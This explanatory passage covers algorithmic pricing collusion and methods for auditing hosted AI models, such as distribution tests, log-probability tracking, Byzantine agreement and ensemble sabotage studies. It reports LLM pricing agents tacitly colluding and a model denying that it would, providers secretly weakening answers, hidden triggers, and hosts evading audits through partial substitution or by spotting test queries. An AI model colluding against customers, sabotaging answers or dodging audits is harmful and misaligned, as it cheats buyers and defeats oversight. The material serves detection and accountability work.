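where p is its own price, r is its rival's price, and a is 80 on quiet days and 120 on busy ones. Each unit costs $10 to supply. If the firms built their own algorithms, competition would lead them to charge about $33 on quiet days and $47 on busy ones. In Harrington's model, the vendor's algorithm charges $30 and $50. The average price is $40 either way, but customers buy more on busy days, when they now pay more. If the two kinds of day are equally common, the firms together earn about $22 more per day before the vendor's fee, and customers are about $78 worse off.

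The effect on average prices depends on the economic model. In an earlier paper, *Third Party Pricing Algorithm and the Intensity of Competition* (2020), Harrington found that average prices rose even when only one firm bought the algorithm. In *Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing*, Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal found that sellers' prices become more correlated when algorithms can use shared data to respond to demand for a rival's product, and more so with a common vendor than with independently designed algorithms.

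Clients have little reason to investigate any of this. A firm that compares its profits before and after buying the software may see the improvement it paid for. A held-out test would show that the algorithm forecasts demand well, and comparing the model with a reference copy would confirm that the vendor had delivered what it promised. The firm's customers lose, but they have no contract with the vendor and can't inspect its algorithm.

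### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

High prices can also emerge when nobody designs an algorithm to produce them. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and co-workers showed this with Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error. Two programs set prices for competing firms, round after round. Each keeps a table of scores, Q(s, p), that estimates how much profit will follow if it charges p after the firms' last prices were s. After each round it updates the score:

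Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, p′)].

Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new pair of prices, and the maximum is over every price p′ the program could charge next. The learning rate α sets how fast new experience replaces old, and δ sets the weight of future profits.

After long training, the programs kept prices above the competitive level, although nothing in the formula refers to collusion. They had learned strategies that resembled punishment, in which one program responds to a rival's price cut by lowering its own price for several rounds, then gradually raising it again. The price cut therefore loses more profit in later rounds than it gains at first.

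Sceptics doubted that this would matter in real markets, because Q-learning needs long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit it. Language models come already trained, so Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) repeated the experiment with GPT-4 in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. Two copies set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next round. The agents could communicate only through prices, and nobody told them that their competitor was a computer.

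If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

units, where the final 1 represents customers who buy from neither firm. With a unit cost of $1, this formula gives a competitive price of about $1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about $1.92.

The researchers tried two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both told the agents to maximise long-run profit. One repeated that goal, while the other reminded them that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Even with the reminder, prices averaged $1.69 over the last 50 rounds, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. Without it, prices were higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the highest possible. A client could therefore raise prices unintentionally through the wording of its instructions.

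To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged about 4 cents more on average. Notes about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by almost the same amount. The agents also responded mildly to each other's prices. Under the instructions that led to higher prices, a 10-cent cut by one agent predicted a cut of about 1 cent by the other in the next round.

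High prices persisted when demand varied at random, when one firm had a better product, and when the two agents had different instructions. In the last case, the agent reminded about undercutting earned more than its rival, so a client that only wants to beat its competitor has some reason to prefer those instructions. The main results also held in a February 2026 check with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

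In markets with several products, agents can also avoid competing by dividing the market between themselves. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that language models did this when deciding how much of each product to supply.

All these markets were artificial, and real ones have more sellers, changing costs and managers who can override a price. But the experiments show that models can produce something like collusion without their provider intending it. Asking the model doesn't help detect this. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, its answer was no.

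### RealPage and the new state laws

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In October 2022, tenants sued the company and some of its clients, claiming that the landlords had used the software to avoid competing on price. The US Justice Department also sued, and its amended complaint of January 2025 accused RealPage and several landlords of unlawfully sharing information. In November 2025, the department and RealPage proposed a settlement that would stop the software from using competitors' current private data to set rents, and would require any private data used to train it to be at least a year old. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing.

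Harrington reported in January 2026 that the tenants' cases had survived attempts to have them dismissed, but courts threw out some similar cases about hotel prices at an early stage. He explains that an agreement is hard to prove because clients pay a pricing vendor to discuss prices, so these discussions are less suspicious than a manufacturer repeatedly discussing retail prices with competing shops. Sharing private data with the vendor isn't good evidence either, because a landlord can benefit from better pricing whether or not its competitors subscribe.

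Two states have passed laws aimed at shared pricing algorithms. In October 2025, New York banned landlords from setting rents with software that combines data from several landlords to recommend prices. California's law covers every industry and took effect in January 2026. It forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing anyone to adopt the prices it recommends. It also makes lawsuits harder to dismiss at an early stage.

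Neither law clearly covers two shops whose language models keep prices high without any agreement or private data. In *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*, Harrington considers existing competition law inadequate for dealing with shared algorithms. Prosecutors may still give clients a reason to check their models more closely. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, who warned companies in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

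### Better forecasts or weaker competition

Vendors can reply that their software simply forecasts demand better. A hotel that knows a busy weekend is coming can charge more for it, and can charge less in a quiet week to fill rooms. The Cato Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, argues that algorithmic pricing makes prices carry more accurate information, which helps direct investment where it is needed. Higher prices are therefore not proof of collusion. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms Consumer Harm and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that prices can rise in competitive markets after just one firm adopts a superior algorithm, although it says this also harms consumers.

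Harrington proposes looking at how prices change as more competitors adopt the same software. If the vendor and its clients have an agreement, his theory predicts that the clients' prices will rise with the share of firms using the software. If there is no agreement, their average price should stay the same.

A study of petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues comes close to this test. Pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017, but the researchers didn't know which stations had bought it and had to infer it from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as how often a station changed its prices. Stations might have bought the software because their local market was already changing, so the researchers used each brand's overall decision to adopt it to isolate the software's effect.

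In the 2020 version of their study, adoption raised margins by 9% on average at stations with local competitors and had no effect at stations without them. Where two stations competed, margins didn't change if only one adopted, but rose by 28% if both did. Better forecasting should also have helped a lone adopter or a station with no competitors, so it can't easily explain these results. Margins began to rise about a year after both stations had adopted, which suggests the algorithms had learned to avoid competing. Such learning would produce the pattern Harrington looks for even if the owners had never agreed on anything.

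Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found signs of both effects in apartment rentals. Buildings that used pricing software raised rents more in booms and lowered them more in busts, as expected if the software improved forecasting. But wider use of the software in a city was also associated with higher rents.

Good forecasts can make collusion easier, so proof that the software forecasts well doesn't clear the vendor of colluding. A firm that leaves a price-fixing scheme can undercut the others, but it also loses the vendor's forecasts. Harrington reports that the more valuable those forecasts are, the larger the markup a vendor can add before its clients leave.

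A more direct check is to audit the algorithm. An investigator could feed it many different levels of demand and see whether its prices rise with the share of competitors that subscribe. If they do at most levels of demand, Harrington would infer that the vendor probably designed the algorithm as part of an unlawful agreement. He expects plaintiffs to get this access only after a court orders the vendor to disclose its algorithm.

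## Testing a model through its outputs

A client can send test inputs to its own model and study the answers without a court order. How much the client learns depends on how many answers it collects and what it can compare them with.

### How many examples a test needs

Suppose Snoogle's contract promises a loan classifier that is 92% accurate, but the one it delivers is right only 90% of the time. The bank wants at most a 5% chance of rejecting a model that just meets the promise, and an 80% chance of rejecting this one. The number of labelled applications it needs is

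n = [(1.645 × √(0.92 × 0.08) + 0.842 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) / 0.02]² ≈ 1,220.

The square roots measure how much single results vary at each accuracy. The multipliers come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The shortfall is 0.02. The bank rejects the model if it scores below about 90.7%.

Smaller shortfalls take more examples to detect. With the same error rates, the bank would need about 4,720 examples to catch a model that is 91% accurate, but only about 115 to catch one that is 85% accurate. Passing the test of 1,220 examples doesn't prove that a model is 92% accurate, since a 91% accurate model would pass it nearly two times in three.

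The bank also needs a promised accuracy figure to test against. Canim, Kundu and Payne (2019), in *Methods for Accountability in Machine Learning Inference Services*, noted that Google's service agreement for its ML Engine covered things like uptime but not accuracy. If a reseller claims to use a well-known supplier that the client can also reach directly, they suggest sending both services the same labelled examples and comparing the scores.

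Comparing two services takes more data than testing one, because the client has to measure two accuracies. If the client sent each service different examples, it would need about 2,530 per service to tell 90% accuracy from 92%. Sending both services the same examples reduces this number, since two models tend to fail on the same hard cases.

### Failures that a random sample misses

A model's average accuracy can hide a failure in a small group. If one applicant in 20 is self-employed, a test set of 1,220 applicants contains about 61 who are self-employed. That sample is only large enough to detect a drop of around 10 percentage points or more in the model's accuracy for this group.

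Rarer failures are harder still. Anthropic expected its hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 to affect about 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, a client that sends random queries needs

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0003) ≈ 10,000

of them for a 95% chance of meeting even one weakened answer. It must then recognise that answer. If the model normally gets 8% of questions wrong, those 10,000 answers contain about 800 ordinary errors and three weakened answers. Average accuracy hardly changes. Even if every weakened answer were wrong, the client would need about six million labelled examples to detect the drop.

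A client that suspects the provider of weakening answers on a particular topic can focus its tests on that topic. If the provider weakens 30% of answers about training pipelines, a client that asks nine questions about them has a better than 95% chance of getting at least one weakened answer. The client should also ask equally difficult questions about other topics, because a low score may only mean that the subject is hard.

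Repeating a test can show when a model changed, but it produces more false alarms. A client that tests an unchanged model every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 93% chance of at least one in a year. To lower the yearly chance to 5%, the client must lower the chance per test to about 0.1%, which means each test needs about 3,000 examples instead of 1,220. If the provider hosts the model, the client should also use fresh questions, because the provider has seen the old ones.

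A provider might also treat clients differently. The bank can check this by sending the same task from an account with no visible connection to the bank, using a different name, payment method and network address. It would have to remove its name from the loan letters too. Comparing accounts can also expose accidental differences, such as the routing error at Anthropic that kept sending some users to the wrong servers. It won't reveal a provider that weakens answers by topic, because both accounts would get the same poor answers.

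### Comparing texts with a reference model

Grading a model's free-text outputs is slow and expensive. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) avoid grading by checking whether the texts from a hosted model look like random draws from the promised model. The client needs a reference model but no labels.

The client starts with prompts from its own line of work. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 short fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked the model to continue each one for up to 50 tokens. The client collects about ten continuations per prompt from the host and as many from the reference model, using the same settings. With 25 prompts, that makes 250 texts in each set.

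Next, it measures how far apart the two sets are. The similarity of two texts written for the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The distance between the sets is

D = (average similarity within the reference set) + (average similarity within the host's set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets).

Suppose a prompt allows only the answers "approve" and "refuse". The reference model gives each half the time, while the host's model says "approve" 90% of the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.5, two of the host's answers match with probability 0.82, and a reference answer matches a host answer with probability 0.5. D is therefore 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. If the host ran the reference model, D would be zero apart from chance variation.

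A permutation test shows whether chance could explain the distance. The client splits all 500 texts at random into two new sets of 250 and calculates D again, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If the host's model and the reference model are the same, their texts are interchangeable, and the original D should be typical of the values from the random splits. If 2% of the random splits give a D at least as large as the original, the p-value is 0.02.

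The measure compares texts one position at a time, so it can miss differences in how words are combined. Suppose one model writes "loan approved" and "application refused" equally often, and another writes "loan refused" and "application approved" equally often. Each word is as frequent in each position for both models, so D is zero however many texts the client collects. More sensitive measures need far more samples. One of them counts only exact matches, which almost never occur between long texts.

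In simulations, Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had quantized or watermarked. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text.) The test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%, but power varied widely between models. The test always detected a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1 8B, but it detected the 8-bit copy only 8% of the time, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. With Gemma-2 9B, it detected even the 4-bit copy only 12% of the time. It often detected fine-tuning on computer code, even though the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

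### Eleven of 31 endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies, all serving Meta's Llama models. They counted an endpoint as different only if its text differed from that of both the full-precision model and a 16-bit version, and they allowed a 1% chance of a false alarm. Eleven endpoints differed, whereas fewer than one would be expected to by chance. Each test cost at most $1.

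Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. For one Llama model, their outputs differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the outputs of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. But the samples also suggest that Perplexity's outputs were less varied, which a different sampling setting could cause even with the same model. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and says that no audited company saw the results before publication.

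A difference in distribution also doesn't always mean a loss of quality. On programming tasks, D explained only about 39% of the variation in how far accuracy differed between endpoints. A client that cares mainly about correct answers still needs a graded test.

### Hosts that cheat on some requests

A host can avoid detection by using the cheaper model only some of the time. When Cai and colleagues simulated a host that answered 20% of requests with an 8-bit copy, Gao and colleagues' test flagged it about as often as it flagged an honest host.

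This is because, by the formula for D, a host that substitutes a fraction ρ of its answers shrinks D to ρ² times its original value. In the example with two answers, a host that used the wrong model for a fifth of requests would say "approve" 58% of the time, and D would fall from 0.32 to 0.0128. The client would need about 25 times as many texts to detect the substitution. It could probably afford to buy them, but harmless differences between honest hosts would then also become statistically significant.

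Cai and colleagues found that cheaper checks are no better:

- Programs trained to recognise a model's style did no better than guessing when they had to tell a quantized model from the original.
- Models could often name their family or developer, but fewer than 5% of direct questions about their size or quantization produced a reliable answer. A hidden instruction could also make a model give a false name.
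- On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 78.2% and its 8-bit copy 77.8%. On a set of difficult science questions, the copy scored higher than the original.

A provider that recognises test queries can pass the test by answering them honestly. To avoid being recognised, the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary prompts and sends each one only once. The client needs the promised model's weights, because it must generate many answers to each prompt on its own machines.

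It gives every answer a score based on how far down the reference model's list of likely tokens each of its tokens stands. Then it finds where the host's answer ranks among its own. If 37 of 100 local answers score lower, the rank is 0.37. When the host runs the promised model, its answer is just another random draw, so every rank from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The client sorts the ranks from n prompts, r₁ to rₙ, and calculates

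ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]².

This number is small if the ranks are evenly spread and large if they bunch together. Zhu and colleagues found that, for the same number of paid requests, their test was more powerful than Gao and colleagues' in every setting they tried, including one where a 4-bit Gemma model answered only some of the requests.

Both tests assume that an honest host uses the settings the client expects. Real hosts often choose their own temperature, add default instructions or apply penalties that discourage repetition, usually without documenting any of this. *API-TAIL* starts from the observation that such choices shift all of a host's answers slightly, while a substitute model produces individual answers that the promised model would rarely write. The client scores each answer with

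z = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²).

Here sₜ measures how unlikely token t is under the promised model, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of that measure over the model's predictions at that point. The client picks the temperature at which the host's scores centre on zero, which removes most of the shift, and then counts the answers that still score above 3.

To set the threshold, the client runs the promised model under 16 to 19 honest configurations and uses the strictest limit that all of them would usually pass. In one setting, more than seven unusual answers out of 200 counted as evidence of substitution. If a host substituted 10% of its answers, about 20 of those 200 answers would come from the wrong model, though many of them would look ordinary.

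*API-TAIL* tried its test on 26 hosts with no known irregularities, and the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When 10% of the answers came from a substitute model, the test's median detection rate with 200 requests was 99% across 16 combinations of models and settings. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the promised model. When that release ran on its developer's own platform and wrote long answers, the test almost never caught it, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted.

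They also tested versions of the two older methods adapted to tolerate the same honest variation. Neither caught any 10% substitution with 200 requests. The developers of a competing method made the adaptations, so this result is weaker evidence against the older tests than it may seem.

The test is lenient towards quantization by design, because the honest configurations include some 8-bit and 4-bit versions. Hosts that used 4-bit weights almost always passed on short answers. A client that paid for 16-bit weights and considers anything less a fraud would have to exclude those versions when setting the threshold.

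### Watching the token probabilities

A client can learn much more from log-probabilities than from text, because they also show how likely the model was to produce other tokens. Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest evidence available from software alone, but found that they vary slightly with the chip and the software version.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues handle this variation by averaging. They send the prompt "x" ten times, request one token of output each time, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. They send ten more requests on a later date. They then calculate the change in each token's mean log-probability, average these changes across tokens, and use a permutation test to check whether the result exceeds normal fluctuation.

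Their method could detect a single step of fine-tuning in tests on 290 altered versions of five small models. An altered model produced a higher test value than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time on average, compared with 67% for Gao and colleagues' test. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 instead of $146.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found, for example, nine likely changes among 14 endpoints at Fireworks and eleven among 71 at Chutes. A new chip or software update can trigger the test as easily as a new model can.

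Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter returned log-probabilities, and a provider can stop returning them at any time. Monitoring also compares a service only with its own past, so it would not detect a host that had used a quantized copy from the start. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) likewise concentrates on the first token of each answer, because later tokens depend on earlier ones, which complicates the statistics.

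### Re-running a sample of answers

If the provider cooperates, the client can check particular answers instead of comparing distributions. A language model picks each token partly at random, but the same random seed produces the same picks. In Token-DiFR, the provider shares its seeds, and the client runs the same prompts on the reference weights to check whether the reference model would have picked the same tokens, allowing for rounding. The client can feed in a whole answer at once, so checking it takes less time than generating it.

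*DiFR* (2025) reports that this method reliably detects misconfigured models from 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, or 20 to 40 answers of 250 tokens each. The result applies to the whole batch, so the client can't tell which answers came from the wrong model. A related method, Activation-DiFR, compares the model's internal calculations. It can detect small quantization errors from a single token and needs no seeds, but the provider has to supply extra data.

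TOPLOC, a scheme by Jack Min Ong and co-workers, also relies on the model's internal calculations. The provider sends a compact fingerprint of them with each answer. Unlike a commitment, this fingerprint tolerates small rounding differences. A provider willing to send these fingerprints might also offer hardware attestation.

| Test | What the client needs | Cost | Quantized copies | Substitution on some requests |
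|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between texts (Gao and colleagues) | Texts from the host and a reference model | Under $1 per test | Caught between 6% and 100% of the time, depending on the model | Missed an 8-bit copy on 20% of requests |
| Rank test (Zhu and colleagues) | Texts and the reference weights | One paid request per prompt, plus many local runs | Better than the distance test on a 4-bit Gemma | Better than the distance test, but an adapted version missed 10% |
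| *API-TAIL* | Texts and the reference weights | Under $0.16, plus 2 to 8 minutes on one chip | Mostly tolerated | Median power of 99% against 10% |
| Log-probability tracking (Chauvin and colleagues) | Log-probabilities from two dates | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | Sensitive to very small changes in weights, if they happen after monitoring starts | Only if the substitute answers some of the test requests |
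| Token-DiFR (*DiFR*) | Texts, the reference weights and the provider's seeds | 5,000 to 10,000 tokens per check | Less sensitive than Activation-DiFR | Judges the batch as a whole |

### A developer that checks its hosts

The developer of an openly published model has good reason to run such checks, because users may blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, publishes a vendor verifier for companies that host them. The verifier sends each host requests in which the model may need to call a tool, such as a search function. It checks whether the hosted model calls tools on the same requests as the model on Moonshot's own service, and whether the calls follow the required format.

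These results are more useful than a p-value to a client that builds software on Kimi, because a malformed tool call will break its program. They are weaker evidence of which model the host runs, since a host with the right weights can fail if its software mishandles tool calls, and a carefully quantized copy may pass.

### Why a difference doesn't show intent

A significant result shows that the host's outputs differ from the reference under the tested settings, but not why. When *API-TAIL* left repetition penalties out of the honest configurations, its test flagged the promised model's own developer in 27% of audits on short answers. That company had no cheaper model to hide, and its endpoint apparently applied a penalty that the test didn't allow for. Another host openly stated that it added its own instructions to every request, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits on short answers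 and 99% on long ones.

The client's own reference can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues noticed that the standard prompt format for Llama-3.1 gave different token counts from those hosts reported, so they switched to an older format whose counts matched. Without that correction, they might have blamed hosts for a mismatch caused by their own prompt format.

A client that finds a difference should ask the host which precision, prompt format and sampling settings it uses, then repeat the test with the same ones. If the difference disappears, the settings probably caused it. If it remains, the client can check whether the outputs match a particular cheaper model. Even a close match doesn't prove that the host planned to cheat, since some services send requests to a fallback model when they are overloaded. This is still substitution if the host didn't disclose it.

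Passing a test does not prove that a provider is serving the advertised model, and *Real Money, Fake Models* warns against reading its own use of Gao and colleagues' test that way. If a test catches a 4-bit copy 12% of the time, the copy will pass 88% of the time.

### Closed models

A client can't run its own reference copy of a proprietary model, but if it buys through a reseller, it can compare the reseller's outputs with those of the developer's official service. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with five very simple prompts that ask the model to choose from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. When asked for a random choice, models pick some options more often than others, and which options they pick most differs from one model to another.

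The client sends each of the five prompts 1,000 times through the official service and 50 times through the reseller. Suppose the official model picks 7 in 600 of 1,000 answers, while the reseller's picks it in 15 of 50. If the models were identical, a gap at least that large would have about a 1 in 38,000 chance of occurring, according to a standard chi-squared test. The method then combines the results from the five prompts so that uninformative prompts don't hide a strong signal from another.

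Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, passing each off as every other. For the four they examined most closely, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. Each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, after a one-time cost of up to $0.96 for the official answers. These results are for resellers that replace the model on every request. In simulations, the method also estimated the share of requests a reseller diverted, with less error as the number of requests grew. Its main weakness is that a small change in settings, such as a different system prompt, can trigger an alarm for some models.

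*KBF* (2026) tests a model with questions at the edge of what it knows. The method caught all 155 substitutions that its researchers considered economically relevant, and raised no false alarms in 16 tests of honest services. With only 16 tests, though, a method with a false-alarm rate of 17% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none.

Canim and colleagues proposed that the developer of an image classifier train it to recognise hidden messages in images and give clients a tool for inserting them. A client could then mix marked images with ordinary ones, and a reseller using another model would fail to spot the marks. This works only if the reseller can't recognise the marked images itself.

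None of this helps against the model's own developer. If OpenAI or Anthropic quietly served a weaker version of its closed model, the client couldn't use the official service as the reference, because that service would be the one under suspicion. The client could compare new answers with saved ones, or compare answers across accounts, but a model that had been worse than advertised since its release, and equally bad for every customer, would pass both checks. To detect that, the client would have to grade the answers itself, and it could compare the results only with the developer's published scores or its own needs.

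## Comparing models from several providers

A client without a reference model can buy models for the same task from several providers and trust the ones that agree. Unlike a held-out test, this comparison can run on live requests. If an applicant submits a loan application that Snoogle has secretly "cleaned", Snoogle's classifier approves it, while classifiers from two other providers probably refuse it. The bank can then see that something is wrong, even if it doesn't suspect that a trigger exists. How much it can conclude depends on how many of the providers are honest and whether honest models make the same mistakes.

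### Scoring models by agreement

Qolomany and colleagues, who were concerned about providers colluding with a client's competitors, score each model by how close its outputs are to those of the others. With M models, the trust score of model i at a given time is

pᵢ = min(p_max, 1 / [(1/M) Σₖ d(Oᵢ, Oₖ)]).

Here Oᵢ is the output of model i, d is the distance between two outputs, and the sum runs over all M models, including model i. The score is the reciprocal of the average distance between model i's output and all M outputs. The cap p_max prevents an infinite score when the outputs are identical.

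Suppose five models predict how many cars will pass a junction in the next hour. Four honest models predict 100, 101, 99 and 100, and a sabotaged one predicts 130. The first model's distances from the five predictions are 0, 1, 1, 0 and 30, which average 6.4, so its score is about 0.16. The sabotaged model's average distance is 24, so its score is about 0.04.

The score favours the larger group, whether or not it is honest. If three colluding providers deliver models that predict 130 and two honest providers deliver models that predict 100, the colluders' average distance is 12 and their score is 0.083. The honest models' average distance is 18 and their score is 0.056, so the client would choose a sabotaged model.

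Qolomany and colleagues tested the score on two tasks, predicting hourly traffic in the Danish city of Aarhus and predicting the remaining life of simulated jet engines. For each task they trained 27 neural networks to stand in for models from different providers. They made ten of these malicious by poisoning 20% of their training data, swapping high and low labels. In the paper's example, every 174 in the poisoned region becomes 188 and vice versa.

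At each time step, the researchers first excluded any model whose output was more than λ standard deviations from the average, with λ between 0.7 and 0.95. If honest outputs followed a bell curve, a λ of 0.85 would exclude about 40% of them. In the example with three colluders, the same λ would exclude both honest models and keep all three sabotaged ones. If the filter excludes every model, the system sends an alert so that the device can shut down safely or fall back on something simpler.

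Each device could hold only one model and switch a limited number of times, so the researchers also had to choose a schedule. Their fast method produced schedules whose total trust was 0.7% to 2.53% below the best possible for traffic and 0.49% to 3.17% below it for engines. The method schedules well, but these figures don't measure how often it catches sabotage. If most of the models were wrong in the same way, even the best schedule would consist of bad models.

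The prediction errors are more informative. The scheduled models' error was 11% to 67% lower than the individual models' error for traffic, and 0.5% to 15% lower for engines. However, when the researchers varied the number of malicious models, they never included a majority, using at most 7 of 17 in the traffic tests and 3 of 7 in the engine tests.

### Dropbear and Byzantine agreement

*Dropbear* (Shamis, Pietzuch and colleagues, 2022) has the providers check one another instead of leaving the comparison to the client. It is a marketplace in which each provider runs its own model on its own machines and keeps the weights secret. It relies on Byzantine agreement, a type of protocol that lets a group of computers reach a common decision even if some of them lie, stay silent or send different messages to different members.

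Such protocols usually expect honest computers to produce identical results, which different models don't. Dropbear therefore accepts results that lie within a chosen distance of one another. The marketplace suggests a threshold, and the client can change it. A request goes through three steps:

1. Execute: the machine that receives the request forwards it to all the others, and each runs its own model.
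2. Agree: one machine puts requests and model updates in order, so that everyone uses the same versions. The machines exchange signed results, and each finds the largest set in which every pair is within the threshold.
3. Attest: the machines sign the results they accept, and the client receives the results together with a certificate containing these signatures.

The guarantee assumes that at most f of the N machines are dishonest, and an accepted set must contain at least N − f results. Shamis and colleagues used four machines to tolerate one dishonest machine and 16 to tolerate five. A client that collected the answers itself would need only a majority of the providers to be honest. Machines that have to agree among themselves need a larger share of honest machines, because a dishonest machine that stays silent looks the same as an honest one that is slow.

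Suppose three honest providers estimate an applicant's chance of repaying at 0.81, 0.84 and 0.70, and a dishonest one reports 0.35. No three results are within the threshold of 0.10 of each other, so the bank gets no certified answer. If the dishonest provider reports 0.88 instead, the protocol accepts 0.81, 0.84 and 0.88 and drops the honest 0.70. The threshold limits how far a dishonest provider can shift the result, but it doesn't prevent a small false change from excluding an honest result that differs from the others.

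The main drawback is that every request must run on at least four models. In tests without model updates, four machines handled up to 1,005 requests a second, with a delay of 489 milliseconds. Shamis and colleagues compared this with published figures for Clockwork, a system that doesn't check its models and handled 801 requests a second on a single similar machine, with a delay of 50 milliseconds. Most of the overhead therefore comes from repeating the computation rather than from the protocol. In one test, quadrupling the machines from four to 16 reduced throughput only from 849 to 784 requests a second.

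One dishonest model still lowers the group's accuracy. On a standard set of photographs, a group of four honest classifiers was 79.9% accurate. When one of them gave dishonest results, accuracy fell to between 75.3% and 76.9%, depending on which one it was. A weaker group's accuracy fell from 70.0% to between 63.0% and 66.3%. An answer counted only if at least two models gave it, so a correct answer that only two models gave could be lost if one of them became dishonest.

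Language models seem to be bad at running such a process themselves. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) asked groups of Qwen3 models to agree on a decision by exchanging proposals, and one disruptive member was enough to make consensus collapse. Larger groups had more trouble agreeing even when every member cooperated. In Dropbear, ordinary software runs the protocol and the models only supply the answers.

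Another option is to score the answers instead of voting on them. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) reports 71% accuracy for scoring, compared with 64% for voting when two thirds of the models had to approve an answer and 50% when a simple majority was enough. The paper assumes that voters would approve a middling answer if it was better than their own, which may make voting look worse than it is.

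### Malicious members in a group of language models

Clients also have language models work together, for example by debating an answer. *Among Us* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when one of them is malicious. The researchers took five versions of a small Qwen model, each trained for a different field, and added a sixth model designed to give wrong or unsafe answers. They made it malicious using hostile instructions, a steering vector, fine-tuning on bad answers, or reinforcement learning with the rewards reversed. They tested eight ways of combining the models on ten datasets.

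The damage depended on how the models worked together. Routers, which pick one model to answer each question, lost up to 35% of their average score, probably because no other model could correct a bad answer. When models debated or gave one another feedback, the worst loss was about 7%. Averaging the models' token probabilities prevented any overall loss, but this requires access to those probabilities and usually a shared vocabulary, which few clients of hosted models have. Across all eight methods, scores fell by an average of 7.12% on reasoning tests and 7.94% on safety tests.

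Yang and colleagues also increased the number of malicious models in the pool. With five, the score on CocoNot, which tests whether a model declines requests it should decline, fell by 88%.

These results are noisy. In eight further tests with honest models from several families, adding a saboteur lowered the score on school mathematics problems in five tests and raised it in three, once from 56.9% to 79.1%. Small average losses may therefore poorly predict how one more bad model would affect a particular group.

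The researchers then tried two ways of removing the saboteur: the models voted out suspicious members, or an outside judge disabled the models with the lowest-scoring answers. These defences restored 95.31% of the original performance on average, but only about 89% on CocoNot. The outside judge worked better. With a judge, one group scored 87.9% on a programming test, up from 64.3% before any saboteur joined it, so some of the recovery probably comes from discarding weak answers, whoever wrote them. The saboteurs misbehaved all the time, and a model that did so only after a rare trigger would be harder to identify from its record.

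### Honest models with the same mistakes

Honest models often agree on a wrong answer because their mistakes are related. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random errors. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

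Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. A client that bought both would have paid for two models and received almost the same answers from each.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent models a group is worth:

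n_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ].

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. For nine models from seven families, φ was 0.391, so the group was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent models. The first five provided most of this, and at that correlation an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the answer counted as right was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the models' errors are debatable.

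Forecasts have clearer right answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. By Kohli's formula, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models.

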